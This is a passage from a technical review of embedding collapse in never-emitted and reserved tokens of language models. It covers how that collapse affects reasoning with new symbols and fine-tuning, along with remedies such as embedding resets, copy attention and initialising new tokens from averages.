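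*LLMs universally learn a feature representing token frequency* fits a direction to the logarithm of token frequency across the whole vocabulary in 20 models, with correlations typically around 0.9. In untied models, both the input embedding and unembedding matrices have such a direction, and the correlation is sometimes stronger in the input matrix. The shared push cannot explain the direction in the input matrix, because it does not act on input embeddings. A commenter suggested that the direction might only reflect the absence of other learned features in rare tokens. That could be true of input embeddings that stayed near their starting values, but not of unembeddings.

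Unembeddings are also arranged more consistently across models than input embeddings are. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared token similarities across model sizes. In the untied Llama 3 models, the similarities between unembeddings closely matched from one model to another, but the similarities between input embeddings did not.

### Newer models and exceptions

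For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, the evidence is indirect. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* reports that about 936 input embeddings have lengths near 2, while those of some common tokens reach almost 250. The article attributes the short ones to weight decay, but a commenter objected that this assumes the input and output matrices are untied. Miyashita's analysis of GPT-OSS-120B supports the assumption. The largest singular value of the output matrix is 21.8, so none of its rows can be longer than that. If both sizes of gpt-oss share a design, the two matrices must be separate.

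Miyashita scored each token by summing the absolute values of its unembedding's coordinates along the singular directions. Reserved slots at the end of the vocabulary scored lowest, at about 0.63 compared with a mean of 9.95. A vector can score low because it is short or because it points along very few of these directions. The 16-fold gap could come from either cause, since at this width a vector along a single direction scores about 43 times lower than a random one of the same length.

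In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a large group of tokens, many of them Thai, Arabic or Hebrew, had almost the same score, about 3.01 against a mean of 29.23. Scores for random vectors of equal length would scatter by about 0.02 around such a value. The closeness of the scores therefore suggests that the vectors are nearly identical. Miyashita concludes that these tokens share a direction, but gives no cosines between them.

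Behavioural tests are even less direct evidence of collapse. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. In Qwen3.8-27B, 11.9% of tokens failed at least one task, and the average across ten models, including two versions of Gemma 4, was 14.9%. Land and Bartolo's stricter test typically confirmed 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary as under-trained. A model can fail to spell a token that it predicts well, so the higher rates in *GlitchPatch* do not show that collapse has spread.

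The base version of Llama 3 8B is an exception to the shared direction. According to *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding*, the weights of its special tokens are zero in the original release, and the repaired version replaces three of them in both matrices with the average of the other tokens. AI Engineer's summary of a 2024 talk by Daniel Han also describes zero entries among the model's unused tokens. Zero vectors have no direction, so these tokens have collapsed only in distance. The shared push is unlikely to leave an unembedding at exactly zero, so Meta may have excluded these rows from the loss or overwritten them after training.

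## Effects on reasoning with new symbols and on fine-tuning

The collapse has practical consequences when someone uses never-emitted tokens as new symbols in a prompt or as new vocabulary in fine-tuning. The model may never write such a token because training has lowered its logit in every context (suppression), or it may fail to distinguish several of these tokens because their vectors have become too similar (confusion).

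Even a short logic problem can produce suppression. Suppose a model is given the rule "If A then U", where U is a never-emitted token, and the single fact A, and is asked whether U is true. If the model writes out its reasoning, it must write "U" as a new fact before it can answer yes. In one example from Lazić and colleagues, the fact was "enchanting" and the rule led from "enchanting" to an unseen token. The model copied the rule as "If enchanting then perfect", derived several irrelevant facts and answered no. In another, the unseen token was already among the facts, but the model left it out when restating them and again answered no. Most of the errors were "no" answers where the correct answer was "yes".

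Confusion requires at least two never-emitted tokens. Suppose the rule is "If U1 then U2", the only fact is U3, and the question is whether U2 is true. The correct answer is no, but a model that cannot distinguish U3 from U1 will apply the rule and answer yes. A tied model can confuse the symbols both when reading them and when writing them.

### Copying is hard even without collapse

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, studied template tasks, in which a model trains on patterns filled with one set of symbols and is tested on the same patterns filled with another. One such task is to label "AA" as +1 and "AB" as −1, where A and B stand for any two different symbols. They proved that a wide one-layer transformer learns any such task if it sees enough examples and they are varied enough, even if only its output layer is trained.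 The answer in these tasks is a number, so the model never has to output a symbol it didn't see in training.

Writing one is harder. In their simplest copying task, the input is a single token and the model has to repeat it. With one attention layer and tied vectors $e_i$, the logit of token $j$ after token $i$ is $e_j\cdot Me_i$, where $M$ is a product of the layer's weight matrices. The first training steps mostly add terms of the form $e_ie_i^{\top}$ to $M$, one for each training symbol. An unseen token $u$ therefore gains

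$$\sum_i (u\cdot e_i)^2$$

in its own logit, up to a constant. For random vectors of length 1 with $d$ entries, each term averages $1/d$, so $n$ training symbols contribute about $n/d$. A training symbol gains at least 1 from its own term. As the width $d$ grows, the unseen token's gain disappears, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that the loss on unseen symbols then does not fall at the start of training.

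Their remedy adds one trainable number $b$ to each attention head, which changes $M$ to $M + bI$. This raises the logit of any repeated token by $b|u|^2$, whether or not the token occurred in training. A second number per head helps attention detect that two symbols are the same. In GPT-2, the two changes added 288 parameters and lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 16.83 to 16.40. On template tasks, they reduced the data needed by about a factor of ten.

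The formula also suggests why varied training symbols help. When there are many more symbols than dimensions, the terms $e_ie_i^{\top}$ add up to roughly $n/d$ times the identity matrix, so the model learns to copy symbols in general. This case falls outside the theorem, which applies in the limit of infinite width. Collapse does not cause the difficulty with new symbols, because the difficulty exists at the start of training, when all vectors are still random and distinct.

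### Resetting embeddings during training

The idea of resetting embeddings came from work on adapting models to new languages. In *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa, a 12-layer model, on English text and replaced all its embeddings with new random values every 1,000 updates. They then trained a new embedding layer for each of several other languages on only 5 million tokens, keeping the rest of the network fixed. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 53.3% for a model trained without resets. Resets raised accuracy in Thai from 35.3% to 59.7%, but lowered it slightly in Vietnamese and from 86.1% to 85.1% in English.

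In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) applied the method to unseen symbols. They first examined BERT models saved at different points in training. In sentences of the form "The [noun] is [adjective]", they replaced both words with random vectors and tested whether a simple classifier could identify the parts of speech from the model's seventh layer. Accuracy rose early in training and then fell to chance. Pythia-1.4B showed the same pattern on the syllogism "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are" when X was an unseen token. Its accuracy with the unseen token eventually dropped below chance, while its accuracy with ordinary symbols became almost perfect.

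A more likely cause of these results than suppression or confusion is that the later layers adapt to trained embeddings and no longer handle unfamiliar vectors well. Suppression does not explain the results because the classifier does not require the model to write anything and the answer to the syllogism is an ordinary letter, nor does confusion, because random vectors are easy to tell apart.

Anand and colleagues trained small BERT-style models on an artificial grammar task and reset the embeddings every 1,000 steps. Accuracy on unseen tokens became nearly perfect, but the models no longer stored useful information about common words in their embeddings. Stopping the resets after an initial period preserved both abilities. Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 had little or no effect on the failure with rare tokens.

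They used a milder method on an existing model. While fine-tuning GPT-2 large on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps, they gave about 10% of the tokens in each batch random input vectors and restored the original embedding matrix after every step. Accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with ordinary symbols fell only from 93.3% to 92.3%. Since the embeddings stayed the same, the improvement came entirely from the rest of the network.

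### The logic experiments

Lazić and colleagues combined resets with a copying mechanism. Their models had 10 layers, tied matrices and 60 to 75 million parameters, and each vocabulary contained 100 held-out tokens. Each problem had 5 to 20 symbols and up to 40 rules, and the query was true about half the time. The models learned to write out forward chaining, a procedure that applies the rules to the known facts until it derives the query or finds nothing new. A program generated 256 new problems for each of the 50,000 training steps, or 12.8 million in total.

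The training problems used a total of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 different symbols. After training, Lazić and colleagues tested each model on three versions of 2,048 problems. The first version used only training symbols, the second replaced the query with a held-out token, and the third replaced every symbol with held-out tokens. Replacing only the query mainly tests for suppression, while replacing every symbol also tests for confusion.

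They compared four treatments of the shared matrix. Its vectors were trained normally, frozen at their random starting values, re-randomized every 100 steps throughout training, or re-randomized only during the first 10,000 steps. They ran each treatment with and without copy attention, an addition based on a proposal by Boix-Adserà and colleagues.

Copy attention gives the output layer direct access to the input embeddings:

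$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{YW_QW_K^{\top}Y^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)XW_E, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\mathrm{norm}(Y_L + Z)\,W_E^{\top}\right)$$

Here $Y$ holds the vectors that enter the last layer, $Y_L$ the vectors that leave it, and $XW_E$ the input embeddings of the tokens in the context. Attention covers only the current and earlier positions. The model generates the next token as follows.

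1. It compares the current position with each earlier one and assigns attention weights that add up to 1.
2. It averages the input embeddings at those positions, using these weights. Ordinary attention would instead average vectors that earlier layers and a learned matrix have transformed.
3. It adds this average to the last layer's output and normalises the sum.
4. It takes the dot product with every unembedding. Because the matrices are tied, the embedding of a copied token is also its unembedding, so its logit rises.

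Steps 2 to 4 do not depend on whether the token occurred in training. The copying heads have their own query and key matrices, so what the model copies need not depend on its other attention.

All the models did well on problems with training symbols. The table summarises how they handled held-out ones.

| Shared vectors | Standard model | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Fails with even one held-out symbol | Handles a held-out query after training on 9,600 symbols, but fails when all symbols are held out |
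| Frozen | Generalises | Generalises with higher accuracy, or from fewer training symbols |
| Reset throughout | Generalises from enough training symbols | Generalises |
| Reset for 10,000 steps | Fails once the resets stop | Generalises, except after training on only 150 symbols |

Copy attention thus largely overcomes suppression when the training symbols are varied enough. Early in training, the models with 600 and 2,400 symbols could also copy a held-out query, but they later lost this ability. However varied their training symbols were, the models did not solve the problems in which every symbol was held out, which is expected if they confuse these symbols with one another.

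An ordinary transformer can learn to copy unseen tokens if their vectors are frozen. Freezing prevents training from pushing these vectors away from the hidden states, which would normally lower the tokens' logits. The push resumes when temporary resets end, which would explain why the standard model then fails.

### How similar can two symbols be?

A simple calculation shows how collapse interferes with copying. Suppose U1 and U2 have vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$, and copy attention gives U1 the weight $w$ and U2 the weight $1-w$. Before normalisation, U1's logit exceeds U2's by

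$$(2w-1)(1-c)$$

If the copied vector dominates the sum, normalisation scales it up to a length of about 32 at a width of 1,024. This gives the following logit differences.

| Attention on U1 | Cosine 0 | Cosine 0.9 | Cosine 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8.9 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 28 | 2.6 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 32 | 3.2 | 0.32 |

At a cosine of 0.9, full attention on U1 makes it about 25 times as probable as U2, but 60% attention makes it only about twice as probable. At 0.99, full attention makes U1 only 1.4 times as probable. Longer vectors would increase all these ratios.

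The calculation fits the result for temporary resets with copy attention. Those models still solved the problems even though their held-out tokens returned to a cosine of about 0.9. Lazić and colleagues suggest that attention had become sharp enough to separate the symbols. A cosine of 0.9 is therefore not enough to cause failure, although a stronger collapse could be.

### Does collapse cause the failures?

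Lazić and colleagues argue that collapse explains both the confusion between symbols and the benefit of resets. Their comparisons support a role for collapse, but freezing and resetting also change what the rest of the network learns. A frozen or frequently reset embedding cannot store facts about a particular symbol, so the rest of the network has to rely on context. The network also has to process random vectors throughout training, so a held-out token's vector resembles inputs it was trained on.

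The earlier experiments show that these other changes matter. The BERT models of Anand and colleagues failed on random vectors, even though these had not collapsed. In the language experiments, every embedding was retrained before testing, so any advantage of resets had to come from the rest of the network. Collapse may add to the difficulty in both kinds of model, but it cannot fully explain why resets help.

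Lazić and colleagues also tried freezing or resetting only the symbol tokens, leaving the vectors of words such as "If" and "Facts" to train normally. Contrary to their expectation, this worked worse than freezing or resetting the whole matrix. If collapsed symbols were the only problem, the two should have worked about equally well. One possible reason for the difference is that the vectors of the trained words drift in a common direction, which makes the random symbol vectors less like the vectors the network was trained on. Also, if the held-out tokens were not among those frozen or reset, they would have collapsed as usual.

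A more direct test would be to take a normally trained model with copy attention and replace only the held-out tokens' vectors with random ones before testing. If accuracy recovered, the collapse or suppression of those vectors would be the cause of the failure; otherwise, the cause would be in the rest of the network. The reverse test would be to put collapsed vectors into a model trained with frozen embeddings.

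Lazić and colleagues also trained models with resets 1,000 steps apart. If the vectors start at length 1, full Adam steps at the peak learning rate would raise the cosine between held-out tokens to about 0.09 in 100 steps and 0.91 in 1,000. Testing one of these models just before and just after a reset would show how much its accuracy depends on the current vectors.

### The cost of the remedies

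Freezing embeddings is a poor solution for a general language model. Lazić and colleagues trained models with 4 to 16 layers on C4, a large collection of web text, and found considerably higher loss with frozen embeddings than with trainable ones. Copy attention lowered the loss slightly, especially in small models and early in training. Gradient gating might prevent suppression while letting common embeddings train, but it has not yet been tested on unseen symbols.

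Another option is to spell new symbols with several familiar tokens. Lazić and colleagues trained models on symbols of up to two, three, four or five letters, with each letter a separate token. The models handled new letter combinations of lengths seen in training well, but accuracy fell when a symbol was even one letter longer. Models trained on short symbols often cut longer ones off. In models trained on symbols of up to four or five letters, accuracy on longer symbols fell further when the query began with the same letters as another symbol. Spelling symbols out avoids untrained vectors, but the model must then recognise and reproduce a sequence of tokens.

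### Fine-tuning Gemma 3 with unused tokens

Unlike the held-out symbols in these tests, reserved tokens are trained by developers before use, so the practical question is how much their starting vectors slow training. Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on logic problems with 80 single-token symbols, which were either reserved tokens, English adjectives, or single and repeated letters. They updated all the model's parameters, used a constant learning rate of 0.00005 and 128 problems per step, and ran each version with four random seeds. The 512 test problems used the same symbols as the training problems.

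With letters or adjectives, the model reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps. With reserved tokens, it needed about 5,000 steps, or roughly 640,000 training problems instead of 64,000. The runs with letters were the most stable.

The slowdown is large, but the experiment does not show that collapse caused it. Letters and adjectives already have trained meanings, and the model has often seen letters used as variables and can already read, copy and write both kinds of token. A reserved token has none of these advantages, even if its vector is completely different from the others.

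The experiment lacks a control run in which the same reserved tokens start with new, distinct vectors. Random vectors with the length of ordinary embeddings would remove the collapse without adding meaning. If training still took 5,000 steps, the main problem would be that the tokens lack meaning and the model lacks practice with them. Starting the reserved tokens from the vectors of 80 adjectives would test how much a trained vector helps when the token is new.

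Suppression may also explain more of the delay than confusion does. This model's reserved tokens have a mean cosine of 0.78, and the small logic models could still separate their symbols at 0.9. Repeating the test on the larger Gemma 3 models, where the reserved tokens are much less alike, would help distinguish the two explanations. If similarity is the main cause, the difference between reserved and ordinary tokens should be smaller in those models.

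### Starting new tokens at the average

Developers can overwrite collapsed vectors before fine-tuning, but they must then choose starting values, as they do when adding new rows to a vocabulary. Small random values are the simplest choice, but they can badly disrupt the output because Adam's mean shift may have made the trained tokens' logits strongly negative. In one of Kar's language models, a new token with a vector near the origin would start with a logit about 47 above the average and could take almost all the probability.

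John Hewitt's *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models* (2021) recommends starting each new token at the average of the existing embeddings. Its logit is then the average of the old logits, and because the exponential function is convex,

$$e^{\bar{\ell}} \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_j e^{\ell_j}$$

for a vocabulary of $n$ tokens. Adding $k$ new tokens therefore raises the softmax denominator by at most a factor of $1 + k/n$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new predictions from the old ones, a measure of how much they differ, is at most $\ln(1+k/n)$. With 25,600 new tokens and 131,072 old ones, this limit is 0.18, and the new tokens together take at most 16% of the probability. Output embedding centering would also largely avoid the problem.

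The drawback is that all new tokens start at the same point, so they are completely collapsed from the outset. The widely used Hugging Face Transformers library initializes new tokens this way by default, but adds a little random noise. *Beyond Initialization Loss* (Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) gives a variance setting of $10^{-5}$ as an example. At that setting, two new vectors are typically only about 0.3% as far apart as two existing ones.

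Identical vectors separate as soon as one of the tokens is a target. The question is how long training takes to build useful differences.

### Tests of better starting points

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation*, studied this with Qwen3-0.6B, a tied model. They gave it new tokens that form codes for job candidates or items of clothing. Codes for similar items share tokens, so the new vectors should acquire a clear structure. When the vectors started at the average, they still varied along only a few directions after fine-tuning. Vectors that started at random values were distinct from the beginning but did not acquire the expected structure either.

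Their alternative first trains only the new vectors to connect each code with a written description. On the recruitment data, this raised the share of good matches among the top five results by a relative 21.6% compared with an average start. Adding descriptions during fine-tuning instead of in a separate stage raised it by 6.4%. On the clothing data, the method improved recall among the top 20 results by 26% but made one measure of the top five results 5% worse.

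These gains come from extra training as well as a different starting point. The stage with fixed weights used about 1 million training examples, and a second preparatory stage that updated the whole model used another million. The ordinary fine-tuning that followed used about 800,000. A fair test of the starting vectors alone would give the average-start model the same extra examples.

Joshi and colleagues at NVIDIA added 25,600 Hindi tokens to Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, an untied model. They compared more than 20 ways to initialize the new tokens, using the same training afterwards. Most of the best methods use the pieces that the old tokenizer would have split each new token into. The table shows the loss on Hindi text before training and after 50 steps.

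| Starting vectors | Loss at start | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the whole vocabulary | 13.35 | 5.53 |
| Average of existing Hindi tokens | 10.88 | 4.74 |
| Average of each token's own pieces | 7.50 | 2.81 |
| Same, with input lengths adjusted | 7.37 | 2.75 |
| Same, with input and output lengths adjusted | 17.62 | 2.91 |
| Input lengths adjusted, longer pieces count more at the output | 7.26 | 2.72 |

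The model that started from the average of the whole vocabulary needed about 321 steps to match the loss that the best method reached in 50. After 3,500 steps, or about 29 billion tokens, its accuracy on a set of Hindi exam questions was still lower, at 56.4% compared with 62.8% for the best method.

Starting all new tokens at the Hindi average helped only modestly, whereas starting each token at the average of its own pieces helped much more. This suggests that distinct starting points matter, but the pieces also carry information about the token's meaning, which could explain some of the gain. Shuffling these averages among the new tokens would separate the two effects, because the vectors would remain just as distinct but would no longer match the tokens' meanings.

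Adjusting vector lengths helped at the input but not at the output. Averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector, so scaling up the new input embeddings makes them more like those of existing Hindi tokens. Scaling up the unembeddings also enlarges the new tokens' logits, which more than doubled the initial loss. A tied model uses the same vectors for input and output, so it cannot scale them separately. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a tied model, LFM2-8B-A1B, in which each new token's vector is the average of its pieces' vectors. The model's developers expected more elaborate methods to make no difference and did not test any.

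Most methods for initializing new tokens build on existing vectors. *Token Distillation* (2025) reviews work in which random initialization did worse than combining existing embeddings, and notes that even the better starting vectors need further training. These comparisons, made on newly added tokens, suggest that overwriting the vectors of collapsed reserved tokens would help too, but they do not measure how much of the benefit would come from removing the collapse.

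Tokens reserved during pretraining can also destabilise later training. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models whose markers for chat and reasoning kept their random starting vectors until a later training stage. The smaller model learned the markers without trouble, but the larger one had sudden jumps in its gradients, and parts of the network stopped being used. The developers fixed this by setting each marker's starting vector to the average of the vectors for the pieces of its name, then training only the input embeddings and output layer for 100 steps. If the unembeddings also stayed unchanged during pretraining, the developers must have excluded them from the softmax or from updates.

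The Pleias-RAG developers gave new meanings to the last 19 entries of an existing vocabulary instead of using reserved tokens (*Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, 2025). These entries were among the vocabulary's least useful and least trained tokens. As a result, the models no longer have single tokens for items such as the number 737 and the word "catching", and must write each with several tokens.
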